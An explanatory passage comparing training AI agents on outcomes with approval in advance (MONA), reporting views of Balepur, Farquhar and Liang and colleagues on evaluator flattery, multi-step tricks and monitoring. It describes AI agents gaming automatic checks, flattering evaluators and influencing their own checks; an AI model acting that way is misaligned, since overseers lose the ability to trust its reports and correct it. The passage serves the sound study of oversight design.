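Despite their different proposals, people who favour training on outcomes and people who favour approval in advance both accept that human approval is an imperfect guide to what works, that automatic checks can be fooled, and that training makes either fault worse. Balepur and colleagues, who want to train on what happens when people use a plan, would still give preferences some weight. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current agents, whose tricks developers can usually detect and correct. They advise better monitoring instead.

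Researchers disagree about what to do when nobody can be sure of detecting a trick. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators see an action's simulated consequences before rating it, which should make flattery less effective. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to bring back the incentive for tricks that take several steps. They would rather have overseers approve actions without seeing the outcomes, and improve the overseers' judgement by other means. Training on outcomes seems better for a task like rebooking a flight, where a developer can check the ticket again later. The argument for training on approval is stronger where the agent can influence the check, or where one undetected failure would be worse than many missed opportunities.
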